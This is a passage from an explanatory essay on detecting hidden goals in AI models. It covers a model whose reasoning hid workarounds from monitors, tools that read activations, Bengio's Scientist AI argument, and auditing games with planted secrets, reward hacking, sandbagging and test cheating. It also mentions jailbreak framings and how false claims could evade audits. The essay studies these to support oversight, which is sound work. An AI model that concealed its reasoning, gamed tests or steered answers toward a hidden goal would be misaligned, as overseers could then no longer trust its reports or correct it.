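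A model that reasons less isn't necessarily giving false reasons, but the system card also describes cases closer to the nursing example. In two tests, one about destructive actions and one about health queries that include a patient's opinion, the monitor still did worse on Astra's longer reasoning. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On coding tasks that a model can't solve honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more open about getting round the constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this wording evidence of deliberate concealment.

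Astra's final answers, however, were sometimes more open than Sol's. In the patient-opinion test, they acknowledged the planted change more often. Someone who read only the reasoning would have learned less from Astra than from Sol, and a monitor that saw everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI reports that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest about a tenfold increase in the length of task it can complete that way. Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning looks like when told to. If future models continue the trend, OpenAI expects to soon have much less confidence that its current monitoring systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

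Some of the public concern was about Astra's architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. The AI safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and is investigating ways to monitor activations directly.

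### Training a second model to describe activations

In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. This avoids relying on the other model's account of itself, but the answers can be fluent and still wrong, and answers about activations are harder to check than answers about text.

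In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) make the answer pass through a list of concepts that a person can inspect. This resembles a concept bottleneck model, except that it describes an existing network instead of replacing it. An encoder reads the network's activations at each word or word fragment and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder, a slightly modified copy of the network, receives those concepts and a question, but not the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts can't be fitted to the answer.

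The training needs no labels, only ordinary web text in three consecutive parts. Suppose a passage begins "All week the forecasters had warned of a storm", continues "By midnight the reservoir was nearly full, so the operators" and ends "opened the gate". The network reads the first two parts. The encoder turns its activations on the second part into concepts, and the decoder has to predict the ending from those concepts. Training minimises this loss:

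loss = − sum over words in the ending of log p(word given the earlier words of the ending and the concepts)

Concepts that help predict what comes next reduce the loss. Afterwards, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the network assumes about a user, such as their job or marital status. An automated procedure then writes a description of each concept from the passages that activate it most.

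Huang and colleagues ran the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. They tested whether the decoder could report three kinds of information that Llama itself often doesn't report.

**Jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it would normally refuse. The researchers disguised 50 harmful requests using three known jailbreaks and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the jailbreak presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful request half the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. When the jailbreak split the request into separate words, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's success, so the limit had discarded much of the relevant information.

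In the secret-hint test, researchers asked the network for a large prime number that it could not produce unaided, such as the 9,973rd prime, and gave the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the network tended to make up a clever mathematical method. The decoder revealed the hint far more often than the network did. It again did best without the concept limit, with LatentQA close behind.

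**Implanted concepts.** The researchers added a direction for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to the network's activations while it read the word "Hi". Although the decoder was not trained on altered activations, it named the concept much more often than either LatentQA or the network itself.

The third result is the most convincing because the researchers knew which concept they had added, nothing in the text suggested it, and a wrong answer would have counted as an error. The other two results have a simpler explanation. The harmful request and the secret hint were both in the prompt, so a decoder could pass by working out what the prompt said. One LatentQA answer quoted the prime number. The tests also included only jailbreaks that had succeeded and hints that had produced the right answer, so a decoder would have done very well if it reported every harmful request as an intention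 and every hint as one the network was using.

A better test would add prompts where the trick fails and hints that the network doesn't use, for instance because it has already learned a different answer. If the decoder still described the network as using the hint, that description would be false.

### Checking a surprising claim

The list of concepts should help when the decoder makes an unexpected claim. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or about itself, and about half the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the strongest concepts mentioned "legal or formal contexts". They treat this as independent support because the description came from a different procedure.

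This support is weak. The requests were about bombs, bribes and forged passports, so a concept related to law should be active whether or not fear of liability causes the refusal. The decoder's answer came from the same concepts, and the question raised the possibility of self-interest. The same description covers full stops and references to future events.

Huang and colleagues note that it is hard to design an experiment that shows why a model refused. One could at least weaken the legal concept in the network's activations and see whether the model refuses less often. One could also use Matton and colleagues' concept edits to rewrite the requests so that the harm stays the same but nobody could be sued.

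In a second case, researchers had already run such a test. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts were involved in Llama's processing, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the strongest in over 90% of cases. In 2024 Kevin Meng and colleagues had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake. The decoder therefore identified something that affects Llama's answer, but missed it in about 70% of its responses.

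The concepts may also carry more information than their descriptions cover. The decoder receives the strength of each active concept, and a passage of 16 word fragments can have up to 256 active entries. As with the storm probability of 0.51, these strengths can encode information that no description mentions. When the network assumed that a user was male, the active concepts included one for "Jeff" and one for "Luis", a usable signal of gender that a reader could easily miss.

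### Activation oracles and self-explanation

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) drop the concept list and train on a much wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations in place of a few words in its prompt, followed by any question. It learned from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

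One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give clues to a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word, which did not appear in the prompt, 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the network. On another test, where a model followed a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

The testers know the secret, so they can tell when a description is false and how often that happens. An oracle that is right 21% of the time gives a wrong answer the other 79%, and an investigator who doesn't know the word can't tell from a single answer whether it is right. Asking about activations from many prompts might help, if the right word comes up more consistently than the wrong ones.

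*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, so it may score as well as an oracle that reads the network's internal state. This problem affected the hint test above. The secret-word test largely avoids it, because the text doesn't contain the word. The coded instruction may not, since a capable oracle might recover the code and decipher it. The paper proposes training on the model's own outputs and on activations from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task that needs no labels.

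*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) trains models to describe themselves and checks the descriptions against experiments. The descriptions cover what a model's internal features represent, how its activations affect one another, and which input words influenced its output. Existing interpretability methods supply the correct descriptions. If a description names "storm" as the word that decided the model's answer, a tester can remove the word and see what changes. With tens of thousands of training examples, the models could answer some new questions of these kinds.

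A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even a considerably more capable one. This suggests that a model has some useful access to its own computation. But the explanations can only be as accurate as the methods that produce the answers used for training. If a method attributes an algorithm to the model that it doesn't use, as flexible maps did with untrained networks, the model will learn to repeat that mistake.

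### Words the model is ready to use

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced a method in July that doesn't train a second model to write descriptions. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the words the model produces at that point or later, and average this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix *J*. For a particular set of activations *h*, the lens gives every word a score:

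scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here *W* is the model's table for turning its final activations into words. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns them into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to use. They don't have to appear in the prompt or the answer.

The researchers tested whether these words play a part in the computation by swapping them, much as in an interchange intervention. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced the "spider" part of the activations with the equivalent for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step like this, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller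 Haiku 4.5.

One possible flaw is that the "spider" direction might partly encode the answer, 8. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers. The animal swap took effect in earlier layers, as expected if the model identifies the animal before determining how many legs it has.

Another experiment found that a readable word influenced some tasks but not others. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so only the swap showed that the choice of author depended on it and the continuation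 did not.

The reverse also happens when the model continues a text whose lines are all about the same length. It breaks its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must be keeping track of their length, but no numbers appear in the lens, and swapping the relevant numbers doesn't move the line breaks. If someone asks the model how long a line is, the number does appear there, and swapping it changes the answer.

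The lens mostly detects concepts the model can express as a single word or word fragment, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers interpret the line-length result as a sign that routine processing bypasses the words the model could report. Asking about such processing can reveal the missing information, but someone has to think of the question first.

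## The argument that hidden goals become easier to detect

Suppose training has left the valley's flood predictor with a hidden goal of keeping the reservoir full. The predictor can't operate the gate, so it can pursue this goal only by giving answers that lead the council to leave the gate shut. If it returns only numbers, the council may be able to detect the goal only by waiting and counting floods.

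A causal model would give the council something to check sooner. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A predictor that pursues a hidden goal through its answers must bias some of them, so that they differ from the answers it would give without the goal.
2. If the predictor computes each answer only from named claims, a biased answer requires at least one false claim.
3. People can check named claims against records and against each other.
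4. Keeping up the bias for long enough to reach the goal requires many false claims that fit together.

If the four premises hold, people can detect that the predictor has a hidden goal without finding that goal inside the network. Each premise has exceptions, and the valley example is small enough to work out some of them.

### Making a shut gate look safe

With the gate shut, the honest flood risk is 0.254. To make a shut gate look as safe as an open one, the predictor has to report 0.044. In a strict bottleneck it can do this by falsifying the storm probability, the flood risk in a storm, or both:

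| What the predictor falsifies | Probability of a storm | Flood risk in a storm, gate shut | Nights of records needed to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.80 | – |
| The storm | 0.03 | 0.80 | 10 |
| The flood risk in a storm | 0.30 | 0.10 | 113 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.26 | 27 |

The last column gives the average time until the records favour the true figures by 100 to 1, assuming that the operators keep their present habits and that someone records the weather, the gate and any flood every night. A storm is about ten times as likely under the true figure of 0.3 as under the false 0.03, so each storm is strong evidence for the true figure, while each dry night is weak evidence for the false one. Three storms and seven dry nights together favour the true figure by about 100 to 1.

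The false flood risk goes undetected longest because the operators shut the gate on only one storm night in ten. A predictor with a hidden goal would therefore do best to make false claims where claims are rarely checked against events.

False claims also conflict with true ones. If storms came on only 3% of nights, the gate would be open on about 12% of nights given the operators' habits, but the log shows it open on 34%. The predictor could remove this mismatch by claiming that the operators open the gate on 32% of dry nights instead of 10%, but the records for dry nights would contradict that claim.

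An easier way to mislead the council is to leave the storm out and report only the log's flood rates for each gate position. These rates make a shut gate look safer, and they match the records exactly. An auditor who only compares the numbers with the records will find nothing wrong, so someone also has to check what the model leaves out.

### Small falsehoods in long chains

With the gate shut, the storm path contributes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the flood risk. The predictor has to shrink this to about 0.03, an eightfold cut. It can do this by lowering each of two links by a factor of 2.8, or each of six links by a factor of 1.4.

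Suppose the model divides the storm path into six steps: a weather front arrives, it stalls over the hills, heavy rain falls, the river rises, the reservoir overflows, and the water reaches the houses. If each step has a probability of 0.79 given the one before, the whole path has a probability of 0.24. Lowering each step to 0.56 reduces the path's probability to 0.03. A forecaster who would immediately reject 0.03 for the whole path might well accept 0.56 for a front stalling over the hills.

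Checking one step at a time is slow. If the gate stays shut and someone records how far the chain got each night, it takes about 39 nights to expose the first false number at odds of 100 to 1. The last takes about 130, because the chain seldom gets that far. But the evidence adds up across steps, so testing all six numbers together takes only about 11 nights, hardly more than it takes to expose a single false storm probability. Small falsehoods spread along a long chain are therefore much harder to find by reading the model than by running a statistical test.

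Such a test needs records of every step. Many of the harms people fear from AI would be happening for the first time, so some steps may not have records.

### Steering with accurate answers

A predictor doesn't have to bias its answers if giving an answer causes it to come true. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI that people trust so much that they vote for whichever candidate it predicts will win, so it could name either candidate and be right.

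Bengio and colleagues analyse a simpler case, in which a marker moves left or right along a number line. Its chance of moving right equals the predictor's forecast, as long as the forecast lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A predictor with the hidden goal of bringing the marker to +10 can forecast 0.75 whenever the marker is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above. Every forecast is accurate, so an audit would find no false claim, but the marker still ends up near +10.

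Bengio and colleagues' remedy is a symmetry requirement called *consequence-invariance*. If two futures are equally likely before any forecast, and one is a relabelled copy of the other, training must treat them alike. A predictor that meets this requirement and forecasts 0.75 at position +5 must forecast 0.25 at −5. That rules out steering to +10 from everywhere, which would need 0.75 in both places. It doesn't rule out steering to 0, because pulling inwards from both sides is symmetrical. They acknowledge this gap and add that the protection grows with the number of such symmetries, which they don't analyse. The valley has no obvious mirror image in which floods and dry nights change places, so how much the requirement would achieve there is unclear.

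The other safeguard is the Scaffold, which openly chooses among forecasts that would each come true if made. This takes the choice away from the predictor, provided the Scaffold's designers notice that there is a choice.

### Agents in the explanations

LawZero's own argument has one part about detection and one about rarity. On detection, Bengio and colleagues expect that if the model can put its knowledge into words, the Explainer's samples will include an explanation involving an agent with goals. Suppose the dam company announces that the gate can safely stay shut. The Explainer might propose "the company wants the reservoir full", and an auditor could read this. If the evidence supports the statement, an honest predictor also gives it some probability, which raises the estimated harm and makes the guardrail more likely to withhold the answer.

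An auditor would need many samples to find an unlikely explanation. One that turns up in 1% of draws on average has about a 10% chance of appearing in ten draws. Raising that chance to 95% takes roughly 300 draws.

These samples reveal agents that, according to the predictor, may be at work in the world. They need not reveal a goal in the predictor's own weights, because the statements explain the records and training never compares them with the weights. Bengio and colleagues recognise this in an appendix, where they describe a malicious process hidden in the weights that supplies plausible explanations but underestimates danger when it matters. Their defence is that training is very unlikely to produce such a process.

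### The bound on dangerous predictors

Part of the argument that hidden goals would be rare is that training never rewards influence on the world. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier designs for question-answering AIs assumed training on future prediction errors. A system trained that way would be rewarded for making the world easier to predict, for example by getting everyone killed. The Scientist AI predictor is trained only to explain a fixed set of past records, and no one is allowed to choose between versions of it based on what happens after release.

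The rest of the argument is a theorem. The designers specify a harmful event. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if releasing its answers, after the guardrail has checked them, raises the log-odds of that event by more than a limit, *A*_safe, compared with releasing nothing. The ideal reasoner *P_n* supplies the event's probability in both cases.

In the valley, the nightly flood risk without any predictions is 0.065, which is −2.67 in log-odds. If the predictor persuades the council to keep the gate shut, the risk is 0.254, or −1.08. The increase in log-odds is 1.59, so the predictor is dangerous if *A*_safe is 1.

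Next, sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, so that each band contains predictors that are about equally far from the ideal reasoner overall. The theorem uses two quantities:

- ***R*_shell** describes networks before training, when their weights are random. In each band, some share of these networks is dangerous, and *R*_shell is the largest such share in any band.
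- ***C*_bad** is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share within a band, at any step.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

The proof is short. Within any band, the dangerous share during training is at most *C*_bad times its starting value, which was at most *R*_shell. The overall chance is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band, so it is also at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. If *R*_shell were one in a million and *C*_bad were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

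The argument depends on the size of the two quantities. An *R*_shell of one in a million gives no protection if training makes dangerous predictors a million times more common. Training could have an effect that large, because its purpose is to find networks that random sampling would almost never produce. For example, a random network is extremely unlikely to understand French, but training finds networks that do.

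The loss bands are meant to address this. Understanding French lowers the loss, so training favours it. Comparing only networks with the same loss removes that effect. The remaining question is whether training favours anything else that tends to come with danger. Bengio and colleagues expect any such link to be accidental and therefore weak.

They state that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Almost no random network has a low loss, so one can't collect a sample of low-loss networks and count the dangerous ones. Classifying even one network requires *P_n*, which they describe as generally intractable. They suggest that testers could instead search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. For *C*_bad, they suggest taking networks with similar losses and checking whether anything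 the training algorithm responds to, such as the gradients, predicts which ones are dangerous.

Bengio sounded more confident in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said that the chance of serious harm would be "astronomically" small, and that properties of the training, such as added noise, help secure the guarantee. In the paper, the effect of noise on *C*_bad is a topic for future study.

The system also has to be safe when the predictor is perfect. The guardrail checks one release at a time, and many small risks can add up. If it permits increases of just under 0.01 in log-odds, 500 releases could together add almost 5, which multiplies the odds of harm by almost 150. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the ideal reasoner's answers, taken together, stay within *A*_safe. For readers who doubt that *C*_bad is small, they give a weaker result that doesn't require it to be.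 As training brings the predictor closer to the ideal reasoner, the deployed system approaches the ideal reasoner's level of safety, but this result gives no protection against a dangerous predictor during training.

### The figure of 10 to the power −20000

To show how rare dangerous predictors might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, it would have to wrongly approve about 10,000 critical messages, or 100 per user. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

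Bengio makes a similar calculation for the board game Go in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. He proposes measuring agency by the number of bits needed to single out a winning strategy, about 664 in this case.

Bengio and colleagues point out that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure does, and errors that serve one goal would not be independent. For example, a Go program that finds one good move will usually find the next, because the same skill produces both.

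Suppose we change the chatbot example slightly, so that one predictor in a million has a general tendency to underrate the danger of this chatbot and wrongly approves each critical message with probability 0.9999. About 37% of these predictors will approve all 10,000 messages, so the share of dangerous predictors is at least about 4 in 10 million. That is still small, but it is far larger than 10 to the power −20000, and training would have to raise it much less to make it a serious risk.

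Errors can also share a cause when there is no goal. An untrained network may return about 0.5 for every question. The guardrail in the formal paper compares the probability of harm with and without releasing a message, so this network would give the same number for both and let every message through. If the chatbot is harmful, the network is dangerous by the paper's definition, and so are most untrained networks like it. *R*_shell, the worst share in any band, could then be close to 1. Bengio and colleagues argue that starting near 0.5 is an advantage because a dangerous underestimate needs a much lower number. This is true of a guardrail with a fixed limit on the probability of harm, but not of one that compares two probabilities. An appendix gives a refined bound that treats each band separately, which would confine the problem to early training.

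The same appendix gives a better reason to expect rarity. It treats a predictor's errors as a vector with one component per question. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions matter for the harm, and the vector points in a random direction. On average, those 100 questions account for 1% of its squared length. If the harm requires 10%, the appendix's formula puts the chance of reaching that share below 10 to the power −313.

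Real errors tend to concentrate on questions where a wrong answer adds little to the network's loss, rather than pointing in random directions. If the 100 questions are of that kind, the typical share could itself be near 10%, and the argument would give no protection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can fail in this way. Their design requires training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, which should help with the questions the designers thought to include.

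### What the network could still hide

Leakage undermines the premise that a biased answer requires a false claim. If the final step returned 0.044 whenever the storm probability was 0.301 instead of 0.300, no record could show that 0.301 was wrong. The council can protect itself by requiring the final step to be ordinary arithmetic that anyone can repeat, since 0.301 × 0.8 + 0.699 × 0.02 is 0.255 whatever the network returns. The Scientist AI design doesn't offer this protection, because the network performs the last step and still has access to the original question.

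Beliefs that the network can't put into words are harder to deal with. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he expects questions in natural language to get honest answers despite them. That is enough if the hidden beliefs never affect an answer that matters. But suppose the predictor has learned an unnamed pattern of soil, snow and wind that reveals the nights when a flood is likely. With the gate shut, it could ignore the pattern and return 0.254 every night. Its named claims would all match the records, and the valley would flood on 25.4% of nights, as forecast. Someone auditing the causal model couldn't distinguish this concealment from ordinary ignorance, although training penalises it because the ideal reasoner would use the pattern.

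Bengio and colleagues treat an optimiser inside the weights as the main remaining concern. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training could produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, which may differ from the one its designers trained it on. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimiser's planning would either appear in the explanations, where people can read it, or cause persistent errors that favour its goal, which would raise its loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one answer to the next.

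The claim about loss is weaker than it sounds. Reporting a probability of 0.044 when the true value is 0.254 raises the usual logarithmic penalty by about 0.26 on average. If questions of this kind make up one millionth of the training weight, an optimiser that answered honestly everywhere else would raise the overall loss by only 0.00000026, which nobody would notice. It also wouldn't need memory to coordinate its answers, because it could follow a fixed rule such as "underrate the danger of a shut gate".

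A better reply is that nothing in training rewards such a rule. A network might learn one by chance, but it would be no more likely to underrate the danger of a shut gate than to overrate it. This reply is persuasive for rules unrelated to making good predictions. It is less persuasive if predicting well requires the network to plan, for instance to decide which considerations to work through first, and if planning ability tends to bring goals with it. *C*_bad would then be large.

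### Size, cost and the need to experiment

An extracted model of a real dam might have 30 variables. If each has three direct causes, the model contains 240 probabilities, and few councils would read them all. A program can rank the probabilities by how much each could change the answer, so that auditors can check the most influential ones first. For example, setting the flood risk on dry nights to zero lowers the answer for a shut gate only from 0.254 to 0.24, so understating that risk could not make the shut gate look safe.

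Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a person or another AI could ask the system to justify any step of an explanation in more depth. The suspected predictor would also produce these answers, but each one adds claims that must be consistent with the rest, which should help the auditor. Using another AI as the auditor would be faster but would require trusting that AI.

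*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum essay, raises two objections to the whole approach. One is that an AI that can't act to gather information will always be behind AIs that can. The other is that data alone can't reveal causes, so a system needs either causal assumptions or the ability to act. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually come before their effects and that people are usually right when they call something a cause. The author answered that a system relying on what people have written would only be indexing their knowledge, and that knowing the order of events doesn't solve much.

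In the valley example, six graphs fit the full log, but only one matches the order of events, with the storm before the gate and the gate before the flood. When the log leaves out the weather, though, the order of the remaining events doesn't show that a storm is missing.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio answers that a predictor can learn from actions it didn't take, using records of what any agent did and what happened next. The valley's log is a record of this kind, but it misled the council because it left out the operators' reasons for acting. Recorded actions help when the reasons are recorded too, or when somebody chose the actions at random. Bengio also suggests using the predictor to estimate how informative each possible experiment would be. A separate agent could then run the best ones under a guardrail, and the results would be used in later training. This would meet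 the objection about causes, although the complete system would then include an agent.

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to cost about as much as current models, because the network and most of the training methods stay the same. Running a full-sized one as a guardrail for another company's agent would roughly double the computing needed, though he thinks a guardrail could be smaller because it would specialise in assessing harm. He also expects better predictions, since a model that has learned causes should predict more accurately when circumstances change. The concept bottleneck results give some reason to doubt this, because most of those models lost accuracy when they had to base their predictions on named variables. No results from a trained Scientist AI yet show whether its predictions would be better or worse.

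Competition also encourages developers to build a capable Scientist AI in the cheapest way, which is to continue training an existing language model with the new objective. Bengio said that the guarantee would then no longer apply. The bound requires training to start from random networks, which are too incapable to pursue anything, whereas an existing model may already have a hidden goal.

He still considers this worth trying, and plans to measure whether deception declines as the additional training continues. He also wants to train models with fewer than ten billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. Most of the open models his team tried lost performance on standard benchmarks after a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. That makes it hard to tell how much the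 new objective reduces capability.

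## What experiments with planted goals show

Nobody knows which ordinary models have hidden goals, so it is hard to measure how often auditors find them. Researchers therefore train a goal or a secret into a model themselves, then ask someone who doesn't know what it is to find it. They call this an auditing game.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers. Further training had taught the model to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

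People can therefore find a concealed objective at least sometimes, but the experiment involved only one model and four teams. A team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer, so comparing a dozen tools would require new auditors for each one. Later that year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the people with language-model agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. In a separate auditing game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

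### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes the word.
- One receives an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, and follows it without revealing what it was.
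- One answers every question as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man), but denies knowing the user's gender.

The auditor was a smaller language model, because people may one day have to audit systems more capable than any auditor they trust. It received the type of secret to look for, a single exchange, and the output of one tool. It then had one guess if the secret was a word or a gender, and five if it was an instruction.

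Two tools changed how the auditor questioned the model. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. In *user persona sampling*, which Marks and colleagues introduced, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. The idea is that training the model to keep the secret when it speaks as the assistant may not carry over to other roles. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, both tools succeeded over 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender.

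Tools that read the model's activations also helped, but less. These included the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words, and a sparse autoencoder. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that they helped less because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be active at that moment. The tools did better on ordinary questions that the model needed the secret to answer. An auditor looking for a hidden goal in the valley predictor should therefore read its activations while it estimates the risk of a shut gate, rather than while it answers a question about its own motives.

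Almost every tool failed to recover the secret word when the questions were direct. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and asking for it in another language while prefilling the reply worked noticeably better.

The secret-word models also show that a planted secret can easily make a tool look better than it is. In an earlier draft of the paper, tools that read activations did unrealistically well on these models because the training data was almost entirely about the secret, which biased the activations towards it. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations.

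### Fifty-six models and a tireless investigator

AuditBench covers a wider range of behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are mild, such as flattering every user, but others are more worrying, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing scoring rules for other AI systems that those systems could exploit.

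The researchers made four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the models readily revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to hide it. The milder version of this training had the model imitate replies that didn't reveal the behaviour. The stricter version also penalised replies that did, and made them rarer.

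The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments), it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's activations? | Success |
|---|---|---|
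| Text completion, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. Without the helper, the three techniques at the top of the table scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone. The investigator often didn't use them, and it never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

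How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as which tool the investigator used. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stricter training. On this hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

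The difference between document-trained and conversation-trained models is clearest with text completion. With the helper, it succeeded 87% of the time on document-trained models with the milder training and 83% on those with the stricter training. Since the four groups are the same size, the overall figure of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when given an empty prompt. The tool therefore seems to recover the training text, and no such text would exist for a goal that arose because training happened to reward it.

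Some of the planted behaviours may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, and the paper's detection method then worked on all seven. The comparison with Qwen suggests that the 13 were the smaller models that Sheshadri and colleagues also released, not the Llama models behind the success rates above. Even so, investigators may sometimes fail to find a behaviour because the model hardly has it.

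### Reading activations or asking questions

In both sets of experiments, tools that only send questions to the model gave the best results. AuditBench included five tools that read or altered activations. On document-trained models with the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, they scored 3.5 points below ordinary chat on document-trained models and 3.8 points below it on conversation-trained ones.

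Results from activation-based tools depend heavily on the quality of the tool, so a poor result from one doesn't show that activations are a poor place to look. Steering adds a chosen direction, in this case one associated with honesty, to a model's activations while it writes. The version in AuditBench often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a better version, which uses a different steering method and new examples to find the honesty direction. On the document-trained models, the discovery rate was 83–91% with the new version, 35–39% with the original and 42–44% without steering. The new version did about as well as text completion with a helper. The comparison doesn't include the models trained on conversations, which were the harder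 ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence without the investigator recognising it. One of their models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which pointed directly to this behaviour, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. In another case, the planted behaviour was to grow increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

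The evidence did sometimes help. One model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when someone brought up specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with prefilling and a helper. The researchers had used this model and 11 others to develop their tools, so the gains might be smaller on a new model.

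These failures matter for the argument that named claims make a hidden goal easier to detect, which depends on someone noticing a false claim. The council could read that storms come on 3% of nights and not suspect that the figure is wrong. But a program can check a causal model's numbers against the log without first guessing the goal. The AuditBench investigator had no such check, and usually had to think of the right hypothesis before it could test anything.

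### When the reasoning mentions the bias

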